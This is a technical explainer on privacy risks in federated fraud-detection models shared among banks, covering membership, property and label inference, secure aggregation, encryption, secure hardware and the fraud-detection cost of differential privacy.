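A bank may have to explain to an investigator or auditor why its model flagged a payment. One popular method, SHAP, divides the model's score among the fields. For the £2,400 payment, it might attribute 0.30 to the new receiving account, 0.25 to the unusual amount and −0.05 to the time of day. These values depend on what the model has learned, so they might reveal whether the payment was in its training data.

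*Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (Gul and Homayounvala, August 2026) tested whether an attacker could tell from a model's explanations which payments were in the training data. The study used 5,000 fraudulent and 5,000 legitimate card payments from the IEEE-CIS dataset, and divided 8,000 of them among three simulated banks for training. It made the boosted trees very deep so that the models would be prone to memorising. The attacker was also unusually strong, because it learned from explanations of payments that it already knew were or weren't in the training data. It then had to classify 1,200 other explanations, half of them for payments in the training data.

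Their proposed fix, DP-FedSHAP, limits the size of each explanation and adds random noise before anyone sees it. The noise is meant to provide differential privacy, a guaranteed limit on how much one unit of data can affect the output. For comparison, they also added noise to the numbers at the trees' leaves.

| Model | Attacker's accuracy | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 61.67% | 0.90 |
| Federated | 51.58% | 0.90 |
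| Federated, with DP-FedSHAP | 49.75% | 0.90 |
| Federated, with noise in the leaves | 49.92% | 0.50 |

The explanations of the pooled model clearly leaked information about the training data, but the evidence that the federated model's explanations did is weak. The attacker got 619 of 1,200 right (51.58%), and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in seven. The study therefore doesn't show that DP-FedSHAP reduced leakage from the federated model, because it is not clear that there was any. Combining three banks' models may have been enough to hide most of the signal, since each payment had influenced only one of them. The study also reports only overall accuracy, so a few payments could still be easy to identify.

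The noise would also make the explanation of a single payment nearly useless to an investigator. DP-FedSHAP limits the overall size of an explanation to 0.8, so no field can have a value above 0.8. With the stated settings, the noise on each of the 40 fields has a standard deviation of about 0.94. Gul and Homayounvala report that eight of the ten most important fields stayed in the top ten, but this is plausible only for averages over many payments, where the noise largely cancels out.

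Adding noise only to the explanations leaves the detector unchanged, whereas adding it to the leaves reduced the AUPRC to 0.50, the same as random guessing on data that are half fraud. The researchers acknowledge that they used a single random draw of noise, split the data evenly among similar banks, and did not test an attacker who adapts to the defence.

### A bank's fraud rate and customer mix

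In property inference, an attacker tries to learn facts about a dataset as a whole, such as its fraud rate or the share of business customers. A competitor may care more about these facts than about individual payments. It could use a bank's high fraud rate in its marketing, or work out which types of customer the bank was gaining.

An attacker can learn these facts exactly from tree models. The calculation in TimberStrike gives the number of frauds and legitimate payments at every leaf of the first tree, and the totals across leaves give the overall fraud rate. If a test in the tree separates business from personal accounts, the attacker can also use these counts to work out the customer mix and the fraud rate in each group.

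Adding the banks' totals together under encryption doesn't solve this when there are only two banks. In the eFL-Boost example, the banks decrypt a combined *G* of −10 and *H* of 25. Bank A can subtract its own *G* of 10 and *H* of 10 to get Bank B's −20 and 15, then calculate that Bank B has 50 frauds among 60 payments. With three or more banks, Bank A would learn only the others' combined totals, unless some of them colluded.

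A neural network's update contains similar but less precise information. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient for the bias in the last layer is the model's average score minus the fraud rate. If an untrained model gives every payment a score of 0.5 and the bank takes one step on all its data, a gradient of 0.494 reveals a fraud rate of 0.6%. In practice, an untrained model's scores vary, so the attacker has to estimate their average, and an error of 0.01 would be larger than the fraud rate. The rarity of fraud therefore gives the bank some protection, but an attacker could find it easier to infer more common properties, such as the share of business customers, by other means.

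Researchers have demonstrated property inference in other federated settings. Vero and colleagues cite work from 2019 that inferred properties of participants' data and a 2022 attack in which a malicious participant learned about the distribution of other participants' tabular data.

### Labels in a vertical federation

In a vertical federation, label inference is an attempt by a party without the labels to find them out, which in fraud detection could reveal whom another institution suspects. *LADSG* (2025) distinguishes three types of attack:

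- In a direct attack, the party reads the label from the gradients it receives.
- In a passive attack, it uses the part of the model that it has trained itself. That part has learned to separate frauds from normal payments, so the party can use it to sort payments by their likely labels.
- In an active attack, it manipulates its own training, for example by enlarging its gradients, so that the joint model relies more on its part and that part learns more about the labels.

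In HybridFL, a bank could try to infer which payments were fraudulent directly from the corrections that the payment network sends for the numbers the bank supplied. If the model gives a payment a 3% probability of fraud, the error behind the correction is 0.03 if the payment is legitimate and −0.97 if it is fraudulent. A fraudulent payment therefore produces a correction about 32 times as large, in the opposite direction. Other parts of the model also affect the corrections, but a bank that receives thousands of them could look for the few unusually large ones to identify likely fraud.

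Starlit avoids this by encrypting the gradients, but its flag collector can still guess some labels. In the earlier example, the receiving banks had flagged 20 of 100 payments, and the tree used this flag for its first test. The collector can infer from this that the flag is a good predictor of anomalies. If it guesses that all 20 flagged payments are anomalous, 15 of its guesses are correct, compared with about four if it had picked 20 payments at random. The encryption does not prevent this, since the collector uses only its own data and the structure of the tree.

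Some attacks need prior information about the labels, such as how common fraud is. *LEA* (2026) presents one that needs none and works in several types of vertical federation, but it takes much more computation than a direct attack.

### Which attacks have researchers tried on financial data?

Most of the evidence comes from other fields. The table lists the test that came closest to a bank's payment records for each attack.

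| Attack | Closest test to payment data | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient inversion by an honest-but-curious server | German credit applicants (Vero and colleagues) | Census, law-school and health records, images |
| Altered model | House sales (Diana and colleagues) | Census incomes, phone sensors, images |
| Reconstruction from trees | None | Stroke and diabetes records (Di Gennaro and colleagues) |
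| Membership inference from explanations | Card payments (Gul and Homayounvala) | None in that study |
| Membership inference from a finished federated model | None | Images |

The last row refers to *Res-MIA* (2026), which attacked an image classifier. No published study appears to have tested property or label inference against a federated fraud detector trained on real payments.

Papers on fraud detection often rely on general research. Panth and Nigam (2026), in *Scalable and Verifiable Federated Learning for Cross-Institution Financial Fraud Detection*, warn that gradient inversion could reveal the value of a payment, the merchant and the cardholder's location. They use the ULB dataset, which cannot show this because its records do not identify the merchant or location.

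The attacks closest to a real payment federation took place in the prize challenge, which used Swift's synthetic data. Two researchers from the group behind TabLeak describe their winning red-team entry in *The Role of Red Teaming in PETs* (Dekoninck and Dimitrov, 2023). Their team significantly compromised every system it evaluated, in both the financial crime and pandemic tracks. Some systems were fairly secure only because their predictions were close to random. A non-disclosure agreement prevents the team from revealing which attacks worked on which systems.

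## What do encryption and secure aggregation hide?

Federated averaging uses only the weighted average of the banks' updates, but in its basic form the server receives each update separately and can try gradient inversion on any of them. Secure aggregation gives the server the sum of the updates without revealing any individual update. The server can still compute the weighted average if each bank first multiplies its update by its number of records, because the server can divide the sum by the banks' total number of records.

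### Masks that cancel

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) presents the most influential secure aggregation protocol, designed for Google's phones. Each pair of participants agrees on a random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own.

Suppose the update to one weight is 2 at Bank A, 3 at Bank B and 5 at Bank C. Banks A and B agree on the mask 37, A and C on 85, and B and C on 54. Arithmetic wraps round at 100, as hours do at 12 on a clock, so 124 becomes 24 and −134 becomes 66.

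| | Update | Masks | Sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 2 | +37 + 85 | 24 |
| Bank B | 3 | −37 + 54 | 20 |
| Bank C | 5 | −85 − 54 | 66 |
| Total | 10 | 0 | 110, which wraps round to 10 |

The server gets the correct total of 10. It learns nothing more about Bank C's update from the number 66, because each mask is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. Real systems use a much larger range, and the banks first convert their updates to whole numbers.

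Two banks can generate their masks from a shared number instead of sending each other a mask for every weight. Each bank has a secret key and a matching public key. Bank A combines its secret key with Bank B's public key, and Bank B combines its secret key with Bank A's public key. Both get the same number, which they feed into a generator that produces one mask for each of the model's weights.

With 1,024 phones each sending about a million 16-bit numbers, the secure aggregation protocol needed 1.73 times as much communication as sending the updates unprotected. For a handful of banks training a small fraud-detection model, the extra communication is negligible.

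### When a bank drops out

If Bank C disconnects before sending its number, the server has only 24 + 20 = 44. The mask that A and B share cancels, but the masks that each shares with C are still in the total. The server could compute those two masks if it had C's secret key.

Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have each participant split its key among the others before the round, using Shamir's secret sharing. So that any two shares are enough to recover the key, Bank C draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the key's value and gives each of the other banks one point on the line. If the key is 6 and the line is *y* = 6 + 4*x*, Bank A might get the point (1, 10) and Bank B the point (2, 14). Together they can draw the line and find the 6. One point alone doesn't reveal the key, because a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. To require more shares, Bank C uses a curve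 instead of a line.

The server uses C's key to calculate that the leftover masks add up to 85 + 54 = 139. It subtracts this from 44 and gets −95, which wraps round to 5, the sum of A's and B's updates.

However, Bank C may only have been slow. If its 66 arrives after the server has recovered the masks, the server can add 139 to get 205, which wraps round to 5, C's own update. A dishonest server could do this deliberately by pretending that C had dropped out.

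To prevent this, each bank adds a second mask that only it knows, and splits that mask into shares among the other banks too. If C's second mask is 48, C sends 14 instead of 66. The server may ask for shares of a bank's key if the bank is missing, or of its second mask if the bank is present. Honest banks never give the server both for the same bank. A stronger version of the protocol has the banks sign the list of who is still present, so that the server cannot give them different lists.

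Banks may not need the steps that handle dropouts. *FederBoost* (2020), which describes one of the tree methods that Ozawa compared, simplifies the protocol by assuming that large organisations do not drop out partway through. If one does, the banks could repeat the round with new masks.

### Adding encrypted numbers

With additively homomorphic encryption, the server can add numbers without decrypting them. The most common scheme in federated learning is Paillier encryption. Its public key is a large number *n*, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a number *m*, a bank picks a random number *r* and calculates

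*c* = (1 + *n*)^*m* · *r*^*n*

keeping only the remainder after division by *n*². Multiplying two encrypted numbers adds their exponents *m*, so the product is an encryption of the sum. Decrypting it requires the two primes.

With *n* = 15, which is far too small to be safe, the updates 2, 3 and 5 might be encrypted as 158, 154 and 193, depending on the random numbers. The server multiplies these and divides by 225, which leaves a remainder of 101. Someone who knows that 15 is 3 × 5 can decrypt 101 and get 10.

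Encryption makes the numbers much longer. *Accelerating Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) compares ordinary values of 8 or 16 bits with ciphertexts (encrypted values) of at least 2,048 bits. Packing many values into one ciphertext reduces this growth, but *FLASHE* (2021) still measured messages 2.4 to 42.2 times their original size across three encryption schemes. For a model with 40 million 16-bit numbers on a 40-megabit connection, a 42.2-fold increase would lengthen transmission from 16 seconds to 11 minutes. With the same increase, a fraud network with 2,500 weights would need only about 200 kilobytes.

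Encryption also slows calculation. According to *Enabling SQL-based Training Data Debugging for Federated Learning* (2021), adding encrypted numbers can take 100 to 1,000 times as long as adding ordinary ones. The slowdown hardly matters for 2,500 weights, but it does matter in a system such as Starlit, which encrypts numbers for each of millions of payments.

What encryption hides depends largely on who holds the secret key. In the simplest arrangement, all the banks share one key and the server has none. If the server cooperates with any one bank, they can decrypt everyone's updates. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (Morona-Mínguez, Pérez-González and Pedrouzo-Ulloa, 2026) studies schemes that avoid this by giving each bank a different secret key, so that all of them must help to decrypt the total.

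Schemes with joint decryption hide each value under a small amount of random noise, and the noise left after decryption can leak information. The usual remedy is to add far more noise, which can easily double the size of the messages. Morona-Mínguez and colleagues instead cancel the original noise during decryption. They prove that, if everyone follows the protocol, it reveals nothing beyond the average, even when the server and all but one of the banks pool what they know. In that extreme case, the average is enough for them to work out the last bank's update.

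Unlike the masking protocol, in which the server sees the total, encryption lets the server pass the encrypted total back to the banks without reading it. This is useful if the server belongs to an outside company.

Fully homomorphic encryption supports both addition and multiplication, so in principle it can handle any calculation. Researchers proposed the idea in 1978, and Craig Gentry constructed the first working scheme in 2009. In Effendi and Chattopadhyay's design, a bank asking about possible money laundering gives the other banks its public key. They use it to encrypt their records, the server runs the model on the encrypted records, and only the bank that asked can decrypt the answer. That bank could also decrypt the records themselves, so the other banks must trust the server not to pass them on. Effendi and Chattopadhyay measured a slowdown of 15,000 times or more, which a federation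 has no reason to accept if it only needs to average updates.

### Secure hardware

The server can also process unencrypted updates inside an enclave, or more generally a trusted execution environment, which is a protected part of the processor that its owner cannot look into. *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (2025) explains how outsiders can check what is running there. The processor produces an attestation report containing a hash of the program and a signature made with a key that the manufacturer endorses. If the hash matches that of the program the banks agreed on, they send their updates to the enclave, which releases only the sum.

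Protecting the server added less than 2% to the length of each round in *Private Computation Space* (2026), a federated system for agriculture. In one comparison, a round took 14.49 seconds instead of 14.40. The participants trained on Raspberry Pis, which are small, slow computers, so the server's share of the time looked minor. But adding up a few banks' updates would take little time on any server.

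The banks have to trust the manufacturer and the hardware, and two attacks reported in 2026 weaken that trust. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, which protects whole virtual machines. The attack lets someone who controls the host computer read and change the protected memory, or forge attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes another attack on AMD processors that lets privileged software extract data from protected machines.

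Other attacks require physical access. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a cheap device that fits between the processor and its memory and makes the memory discard new data, so the computer keeps using old data. They used it to forge attestation reports on TDX, Intel's equivalent technology. Other researchers broke Intel's and AMD's protections through the memory connection in 2025. Intel (*TEE.fail*, 2025) and AMD (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025) responded that physical attacks were outside the scope of their protections, and AMD planned no fix.

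Secure hardware is weakest against the server's operator, whom the banks most want to keep out, because the operator controls the software and can physically open the machine, or has a cloud provider that can. The hardware still makes spying much harder than reading a file.

*DIST-FL* (2026) points out that even with flawless hardware, the operator decides which messages reach the enclave and can restart it from an earlier saved state. The operator could run the same round twice, first with all three banks and then without Bank C, and subtract the second total from the first to get Bank C's update. Swift's 2024 plan, as Dave and Santhanagopalan describe it, combined secure hardware with secure aggregation. If the banks mask their updates before sending them, someone who breaks into the enclave still finds only masked numbers.

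### What the sum gives away

All these methods are meant to reveal only the total, but with few banks the total can reveal a lot. As with the totals for decision trees, two banks cannot hide their updates from each other, because A can subtract its own 2 from the total of 5 to get B's. With three banks, A learns that the other two updates add up to 8, and if A and B cooperate, they can calculate C's. If one of the three drops out, the protocol that repairs dropouts can also let the round continue with only two, so three banks should set the threshold at three and abandon the round if one is missing.

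A combined update can also reveal records. The sum of B's and C's updates is roughly what one larger bank with both sets of customers would send, so A can try gradient inversion on it. A successful attack would recover payments but not show which bank they came from.

*How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (Elkordy, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) derives an upper limit on how much the sum of participants' updates reveals about one participant. Part of the limit is proportional to ln(*N*/(*N* − 1)), where *N* is the number of participants. With three participants, this part is 58% of its value with two. It falls to 32% with five and 7% with twenty. The rest of the limit also shrinks with more participants and larger training batches. In a test with images, the sum revealed less than 5% of the information in a batch once there were 20 participants. Leakage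 grew with the number of training rounds.

These results are less reassuring for banks than for phones. Few bank federations have 20 members, and a curious member already knows its own update, so *N* should count only the others. The derivation also assumes that participants' data all come from the same distribution. *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) notes that such measures describe average leakage and give no worst-case guarantee.

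Adding the banks' updates together doesn't hide a bank's value for a weight that only that bank changes. Suppose the model has an input that is 1 for payments to a certain country and 0 otherwise, and only Bank C's customers send money there. At Banks A and B the input is always 0, so the gradients for its weights are also 0. If Bank C's gradient for one of those weights is 5, the server receives the sum 0 + 0 + 5 = 5, which is Bank C's value.

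*Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (Suimon, Koizumi et al., 2025) proposes revealing the total for a weight only if at least a set number of participants changed it. The overhead was acceptable in the paper's tests. But the method shows the server which weights each participant changed. In this example, that would reveal that C has customers sending money to that country. The method would also stop the federation from learning anything that only one bank knows, and spreading such knowledge is a main reason for banks to train together.

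### Comparing totals from different rounds

The total can also leak if different banks take part in different rounds. So, Güler and colleagues (2021), in *Securing Secure Aggregation*, give an example with three participants, two of which train in each round. With the updates from above, the server would see:

| Round | Banks taking part | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 5 |
| 2 | B and C | 8 |
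| 3 | A and C | 7 |

The three totals add up to 20 and include each bank twice, so A + B + C = 10. Subtracting the first total gives 5 for Bank C, and the other two follow in the same way. The results are exact only if the updates stay the same from round to round, but the updates may change very little near the end of training.

To prevent combinations of totals from isolating one participant, So and colleagues restrict which groups may train together. For a few banks, the simplest rule is to discard any round that a bank misses. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) describes a related attack that uses the totals from many rounds to infer properties of one participant's data.

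### How a dishonest server gets round the sum

So far, the server has sent every bank the same model. *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese, 2021) shows that a server can isolate one bank's update by sending different models. In the paper's first attack, the server sends the real model to Bank C, and sends A and B a version with a layer of neurons that output zero for every payment. Training that version produces gradients of zero. The banks follow the protocol, the masks cancel, and the total is 0 + 0 + 5. The attack takes one round and works with any number of participants.

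A and B could notice that their gradients were all zero and refuse to send anything. The second attack is harder to spot because it interferes with only a few weights, perhaps two out of millions. The server trains Bank C's version of the model so that the gradient for these weights is nonzero only if a particular record is in the batch, and makes sure it is zero at the other banks. The server can then use the total for those weights to determine whether C has the record. In tests with images, the attack detected the target every time it was present. Overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128 images and above 96% in the worst case. Larger batches caused more false alarms because they were more likely to contain a similar image. There would probably be many more at a bank that trains on 200,000 payments per round.

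The banks can stop both attacks by checking that they all have the same model. Pasquini and colleagues suggest two ways:

- Each bank signs a hash of the model it received and sends it to the others through the server. If any hashes differ, the banks stop.
- Each pair of banks calculates its masks from the model as well as from their shared secret. If two banks have different models, their masks do not cancel, and the server gets a meaningless total. This needs no extra messages.

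Both methods require each bank to know the others' real public keys, which is easier to arrange among five banks under contract than among a million phones.

Neither encryption nor secure aggregation protects the contents of training records if the server sends every participant the same manipulated model. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) describes an attack that alters the model to recover these records, and argues that with enough rounds the attack could recover all of them from an average over many participants. Secure aggregation would hide only which participant each record came from. That gives some protection when the participants are thousands of phones, but if only one of three banks serves large companies, a payment of £700,000 is easy to trace to that bank.

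Banks can largely remove this opportunity by calculating each new model themselves. To do this, they need to agree on the starting model and receive the correct total after each round. *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) describes a protocol for medical institutions in which every participant sends a tag with its masked update, and all participants use the tags to check the server's total. Such a check prevents the server from substituting its own model.

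Adding random noise to the updates is a more general defence. Pasquini and colleagues note that the banks must add the noise themselves, since a dishonest server could leave it out, and that the noise greatly reduces the model's accuracy.

### The finished model

NIST distinguishes input privacy, which protects the updates during training, from output privacy, which limits what the finished model reveals. Secure aggregation, encryption and secure hardware provide only input privacy. The total in the example is 10 with or without masks, so the banks end up with the same model they would have had without protection, apart from rounding. Membership inference and other attacks on the finished model work just as well as they would on an unprotected one.

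A group of drug companies accepted this risk when they trained a model on their confidential chemical data. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes their system, in which the companies received the combined model but the server could not read it. A dishonest company could still find out that one of the others had used a particular training sample, but not which company, as long as all of them took part in every round. The companies judged that differential privacy would make the model too inaccurate and relied on legal agreements to cover the remaining risk.

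That compromise suits banks less well. A drug company mainly wants to hide which compounds it is working on, so concealing its name does much to protect it. A bank also has to protect its customers, and if the model exposes someone as a suspected money mule, hiding which bank supplied the record does little to reduce the harm.

Hiding the updates also made it harder for the drug companies to measure how much each member had contributed. A server that cannot inspect a bank's update cannot easily detect whether the bank has corrupted it.

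### What the red teams found

The British and American prize challenge tested whether complete systems worked as claimed. According to DrivenData, the British red teams had two months to study the finalists' papers and three weeks in February 2023 to attack the systems assigned to them. They competed for £90,000, and their results counted towards the systems' final ranking.

The most detailed public account comes from Dekoninck and Dimitrov, whose team won the American red-team prize of $60,000 after significantly compromising every system it evaluated. The team first looked for mismatches between what each task required, what each design assumed and what its software did. It also tried standard attacks such as TabLeak.

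Many of the systems had design flaws because their designers misunderstood the requirements or how the parties interacted. Encryption does not fix these mistakes. A system could encrypt every message correctly and still show one party two totals that differ only by a single bank's contribution, which that party could then find by subtraction.

A privacy test also needs to measure how well the model detects fraud, because a model that has learned almost nothing has little to reveal. Some systems were fairly secure only because they predicted almost at random. The team found that a simpler version of the same protection sometimes gave a better balance between privacy and accuracy.

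Because of the team's confidentiality agreement, outsiders cannot tell which systems used secure aggregation, how much data the attacks recovered, or what "significantly compromised" meant in each case. The findings probably don't cover Starlit, which competed in the separate British contest. The account comes from the winning team itself, but the judges gave the team first prize, which suggests that the attacks were real.

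NIST's *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*, the last post in its series with the British government, acknowledges that the challenge did not deal with real data held in several jurisdictions. NIST has since set up a testbed for privacy technologies and plans another red-team exercise there, but the testbed's first test case is genomics rather than payments.

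## What does differential privacy guarantee, and how much fraud detection does it cost?

Encryption and secure aggregation hide the banks' updates, but the finished model can still expose the records it was trained on. Differential privacy limits what both the updates and the model reveal about any one record. It adds random noise during training, which also makes the model less accurate. In the NVIDIA study, F1 fell from 0.920 without noise to 0.879 under a weak privacy guarantee and 0.791 under a strong one.

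### What epsilon and delta mean

Imagine that a bank trains a model twice, once with a particular payment in its data and once without it. If training involves some randomness, each dataset could produce many different models, some more likely than others. Differential privacy requires these probabilities to be similar for the two datasets. If *A* is the training method, *D* and *D*′ are any two datasets that differ in one record, and *S* is any set of possible results, then

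Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

With delta (δ) at zero, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with the payment as without it. This factor is 2.7 for an epsilon (ε) of 1 and about 22,000 for an epsilon of 10. It also limits what an attacker can learn. Suppose an attacker suspects that a certain person is among the confirmed money mules in the training data. Whatever the attack, the odds that this is true can rise by at most the same factor:

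| Attacker's initial suspicion | Highest possible at epsilon 1 | Highest possible at epsilon 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 99.6% |
| 50% | 73% | 99.995% |

An epsilon of 1 leaves the attacker with real doubt, while an epsilon of 10 would allow a faint suspicion to become near certainty. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) reports that NIST's guidance, *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), treats an epsilon of 1 or less as strong privacy. Organisations often accept much higher values. The 2020 US census used an epsilon of about 19.61, according to *SoK* (2026), a study of attacks on synthetic data.

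Delta allows for rare cases that break the limit. A method that published each payment in full with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would satisfy the definition with a delta of 0.00001, but at a bank with 200,000 payments it would expose two of them on average. Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues (2024), in *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance*, therefore describe the usual aim as a delta well below one divided by the number of records. Roth and colleagues set delta at 0.00001, which is twice one divided by the number of records for their simulated banks. This setting is looser than usual, although their training method does not fail by publishing whole payments.

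### Private gradient descent

The standard way to train a neural network with this guarantee is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. It changes each training step as follows:

1. The bank draws a random batch of payments and calculates a separate gradient for each one, instead of one for the whole batch.
2. It clips each gradient to a maximum length *C*. If *C* is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8). A gradient of (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is.
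3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds Gaussian noise, random numbers from a bell curve, with a standard deviation of σ*C* for each weight.
4. It divides the result by the batch size and uses it to adjust the model.

As a formula, with *B* for the batch and *g*ᵢ for the gradient of payment *i*:

noisy gradient = (1/|*B*|) · (Σ *g*ᵢ · min(1, *C*/‖*g*ᵢ‖) + noise)

Clipping ensures that no payment can move the sum by more than *C*, so the bank knows how much noise it needs to hide any one payment. The multiplier σ sets the amount of noise, and a larger σ gives a smaller epsilon.

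Each step reveals a little more, so the bank has to track the total. The simplest method, adding up the epsilons of all the steps, greatly overstates the loss. A simulated bank with 200,000 payments and batches of 64 takes 3,125 steps to go through its data once, and any given payment has a 1 in 3,125 chance of being in a particular batch. An observer doesn't know which steps involved the payment, which strengthens the guarantee. Software called a privacy accountant uses this fact to calculate a much lower total. Roth and colleagues fixed the total epsilon in advance and used the accountant to calculate a σ that would reach that total at the end of training.

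Training for longer with the same epsilon requires more noise in each step. The NVIDIA tests of differential privacy ran for 100 rounds, although the model without noise improved little after the first ten. A shorter run might have lost less accuracy, unless the noise also slowed the learning.

In the NVIDIA system, each bank adds the noise before it sends its update. The guarantee therefore holds against the server, the other banks, and anyone who later uses the model. No later calculation can weaken it, so the same limit applies to both gradient inversion and membership inference.

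### Payments, customers and banks

The definition compares datasets that differ in one record, and a system's designers decide what counts as a record. Roth and colleagues protected single transactions, but a customer usually has many. Suppose a customer has 50 transactions in the data, each protected at an epsilon of 1 and a delta of 0. Removing one transaction can change the probability of a result by a factor of up to e, so removing all 50, one after another, can change it by a factor of up to e⁵⁰. The customer's epsilon is therefore 50.

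A factor of e⁵⁰ is about 5 followed by 21 zeros, which provides practically no guarantee, although this is a worst-case bound and real leakage may be far smaller. To guarantee the customer an epsilon of 1 by protecting transactions individually, the bank would have to protect each one at an epsilon of 0.02. It could instead clip the combined contribution of all the customer's transactions, which protects the customer directly but also limits what the model can learn from an active account. If a customer has accounts at two participating banks, the epsilons from both banks add up.

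Fraud teams can weaken the guarantee by accident in a similar way. Because fraud is rare, they often copy fraudulent records until both classes are equally common. With 1,000 frauds among 200,000 payments, each fraud would appear 199 times. Rosenblatt and colleagues show that this multiplies epsilon by the number of copies, so a nominal epsilon of 1 becomes 199. SMOTE, a popular method that creates artificial frauds by blending real ones, weakens the guarantee even more, because its effect on the bound grows exponentially with the number of fields. Giving frauds more weight in the loss function does not weaken the guarantee, because gradients are clipped afterwards.

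Protecting a whole bank would hide even the fact that it took part. With five equal banks, the noise would have to hide one bank's contribution, which is a fifth of the average. *Quantization-Tolerant Gradient Auditing for Active Inference-Attack Detection in Federated Learning* (Kuehne-Schlinkert, 2026) reports that noise on this scale made training fail in a federation of five industrial sites.

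Differential privacy that protects only individual transactions leaves a bank's overall fraud rate exposed. Suppose a bank had 1,000 frauds and published that count with enough noise to protect each transaction at an epsilon of 1. The typical error would be 1.4 frauds, so a competitor would learn the count almost exactly. A model update reveals the fraud rate less directly, but the noise isn't designed to hide it there either.

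### What the noise cost in the NVIDIA study

Roth and colleagues measured F1 after 100 rounds at three noise levels. The combined number of missed frauds and false alarms for each fraud caught is 2 × (1/F1 − 1), but F1 alone doesn't determine how many there are of each. The last two columns apply this formula to 1,000 frauds, assuming equal numbers of missed frauds and false alarms.

| Epsilon | F1 | Errors per 100 frauds caught | Missed frauds | False alarms |
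|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.920 | 17 | 80 | 80 |
| 50 | 0.889 | 25 | 111 | 111 |
| 10 | 0.879 | 28 | 121 | 121 |
| 1 | 0.791 | 53 | 209 | 209 |

An epsilon of 10 increases the number of errors by about half, and an epsilon of 1 more than doubles it. The split between missed frauds and false alarms could vary widely. At an F1 of 0.791, a detector that kept its precision at 0.92 would miss 306 frauds and raise 60 false alarms, while one that kept its recall at 0.92 would miss 80 frauds and raise 406 false alarms. For the bank, the first detector means larger losses, and the second means more work for investigators and more blocked customers. The study gives only F1 for the noisy models, so it doesn't show how their errors were split.

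The noise would probably reduce performance more on real payments, because fraud is rarer there. Suppose the detectors in the first and last rows of the table kept their detection and false-alarm rates, but only 80 of 200,000 payments were fraudulent, as in Project Hertha's data. The detector without noise would find 74 frauds and raise about 80 false alarms, while the one with epsilon 1 would find 63 and raise about 210. Precision would fall from 0.48 to 0.23 and F1 from 0.63 to 0.36, which is twice the loss measured in the simulation.

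Even at an epsilon of 1, the federated model scored well above the 0.643 of the local models, which need no noise because the banks don't share them. But that comparison depends on the simulation having withheld some types of fraud from each bank. In the Japanese trial on victims' payments, where federated training found 0.7 to 6 percentage points more fraud, a loss of this size from the noise could easily have cancelled the gain.

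Roth and colleagues call the guarantee at an epsilon of 10 strong, which is hard to justify when it allows a 1% suspicion to become near certainty. The result at an epsilon of 1 better indicates how much fraud detection is lost when a single transaction is meaningfully protected. Protecting customers with many transactions would reduce detection further.

### Why rare frauds suffer most

A model learns a pattern when many gradients push its weights in the same direction. Rare patterns appear in fewer records than common ones, but the noise added for differential privacy is the same size for both.

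A bank that trains on 200,000 payments in batches of 64, with a noise multiplier of 1, takes 3,125 steps to pass through its data once. The noise from different steps partly cancels out, so its total in any given direction is typically √3,125 · *C*, or about 56*C*. A thousand frauds whose gradients point the same way can contribute up to 1,000*C*, far more than the noise, but a new type of fraud with ten examples can contribute at most 10*C*, which is far less. The calculation is rough because gradients change as the model learns, but it shows why the number of examples matters so much.

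Clipping adds to the problem. Focal loss lets the frauds that a model gets most wrong dominate training, but clipping caps each one's gradient at *C*. The same cap limits the effect of giving rare frauds more weight.

Federation makes it even harder to learn a fraud that only one bank has seen, because averaging adds the other banks' noise without adding any examples of that fraud. With five equal banks, the fraud's signal is about 2.2 times weaker relative to the noise than in that bank's own update. The banks in the NVIDIA study had around 1,000 frauds each, divided among a few types, so the study probably understates the loss in detection for a fraud with only a handful of cases.

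Experiments on other data show the same effect. *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019) tested networks that read handwritten digits, using about 6,000 images of most digits but fewer 8s. With only 50 images of 8s, the network could not learn the digit at any epsilon below 10. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) found that clipping and noise both hurt small and complex groups more than others, and proposed adjusting the clipping for each group.

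Rosenblatt and colleagues analyse a simple classifier that sets its threshold halfway between the averages of the common and rare classes. If the size of the common class is fixed, the error from privacy noise grows in proportion to the ratio of common to rare examples, while the ordinary error from having few examples grows only with the square root of that ratio. The NVIDIA data had roughly 200 legitimate payments for every fraud. At Hertha's rate, there would be about 2,500.

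They also compared four private methods on eight small datasets, none about fraud, at epsilons from 0.05 to 5. A neural network trained with DP-SGD ranked last on F1 and recall. The best method overall used differential privacy to create a balanced synthetic dataset, then trained ordinary boosted trees on it. A weighted logistic regression had the best recall. The largest dataset had only 11,183 records, so the ranking may not hold for a large bank. The synthetic-data method also becomes impractical with many fields.

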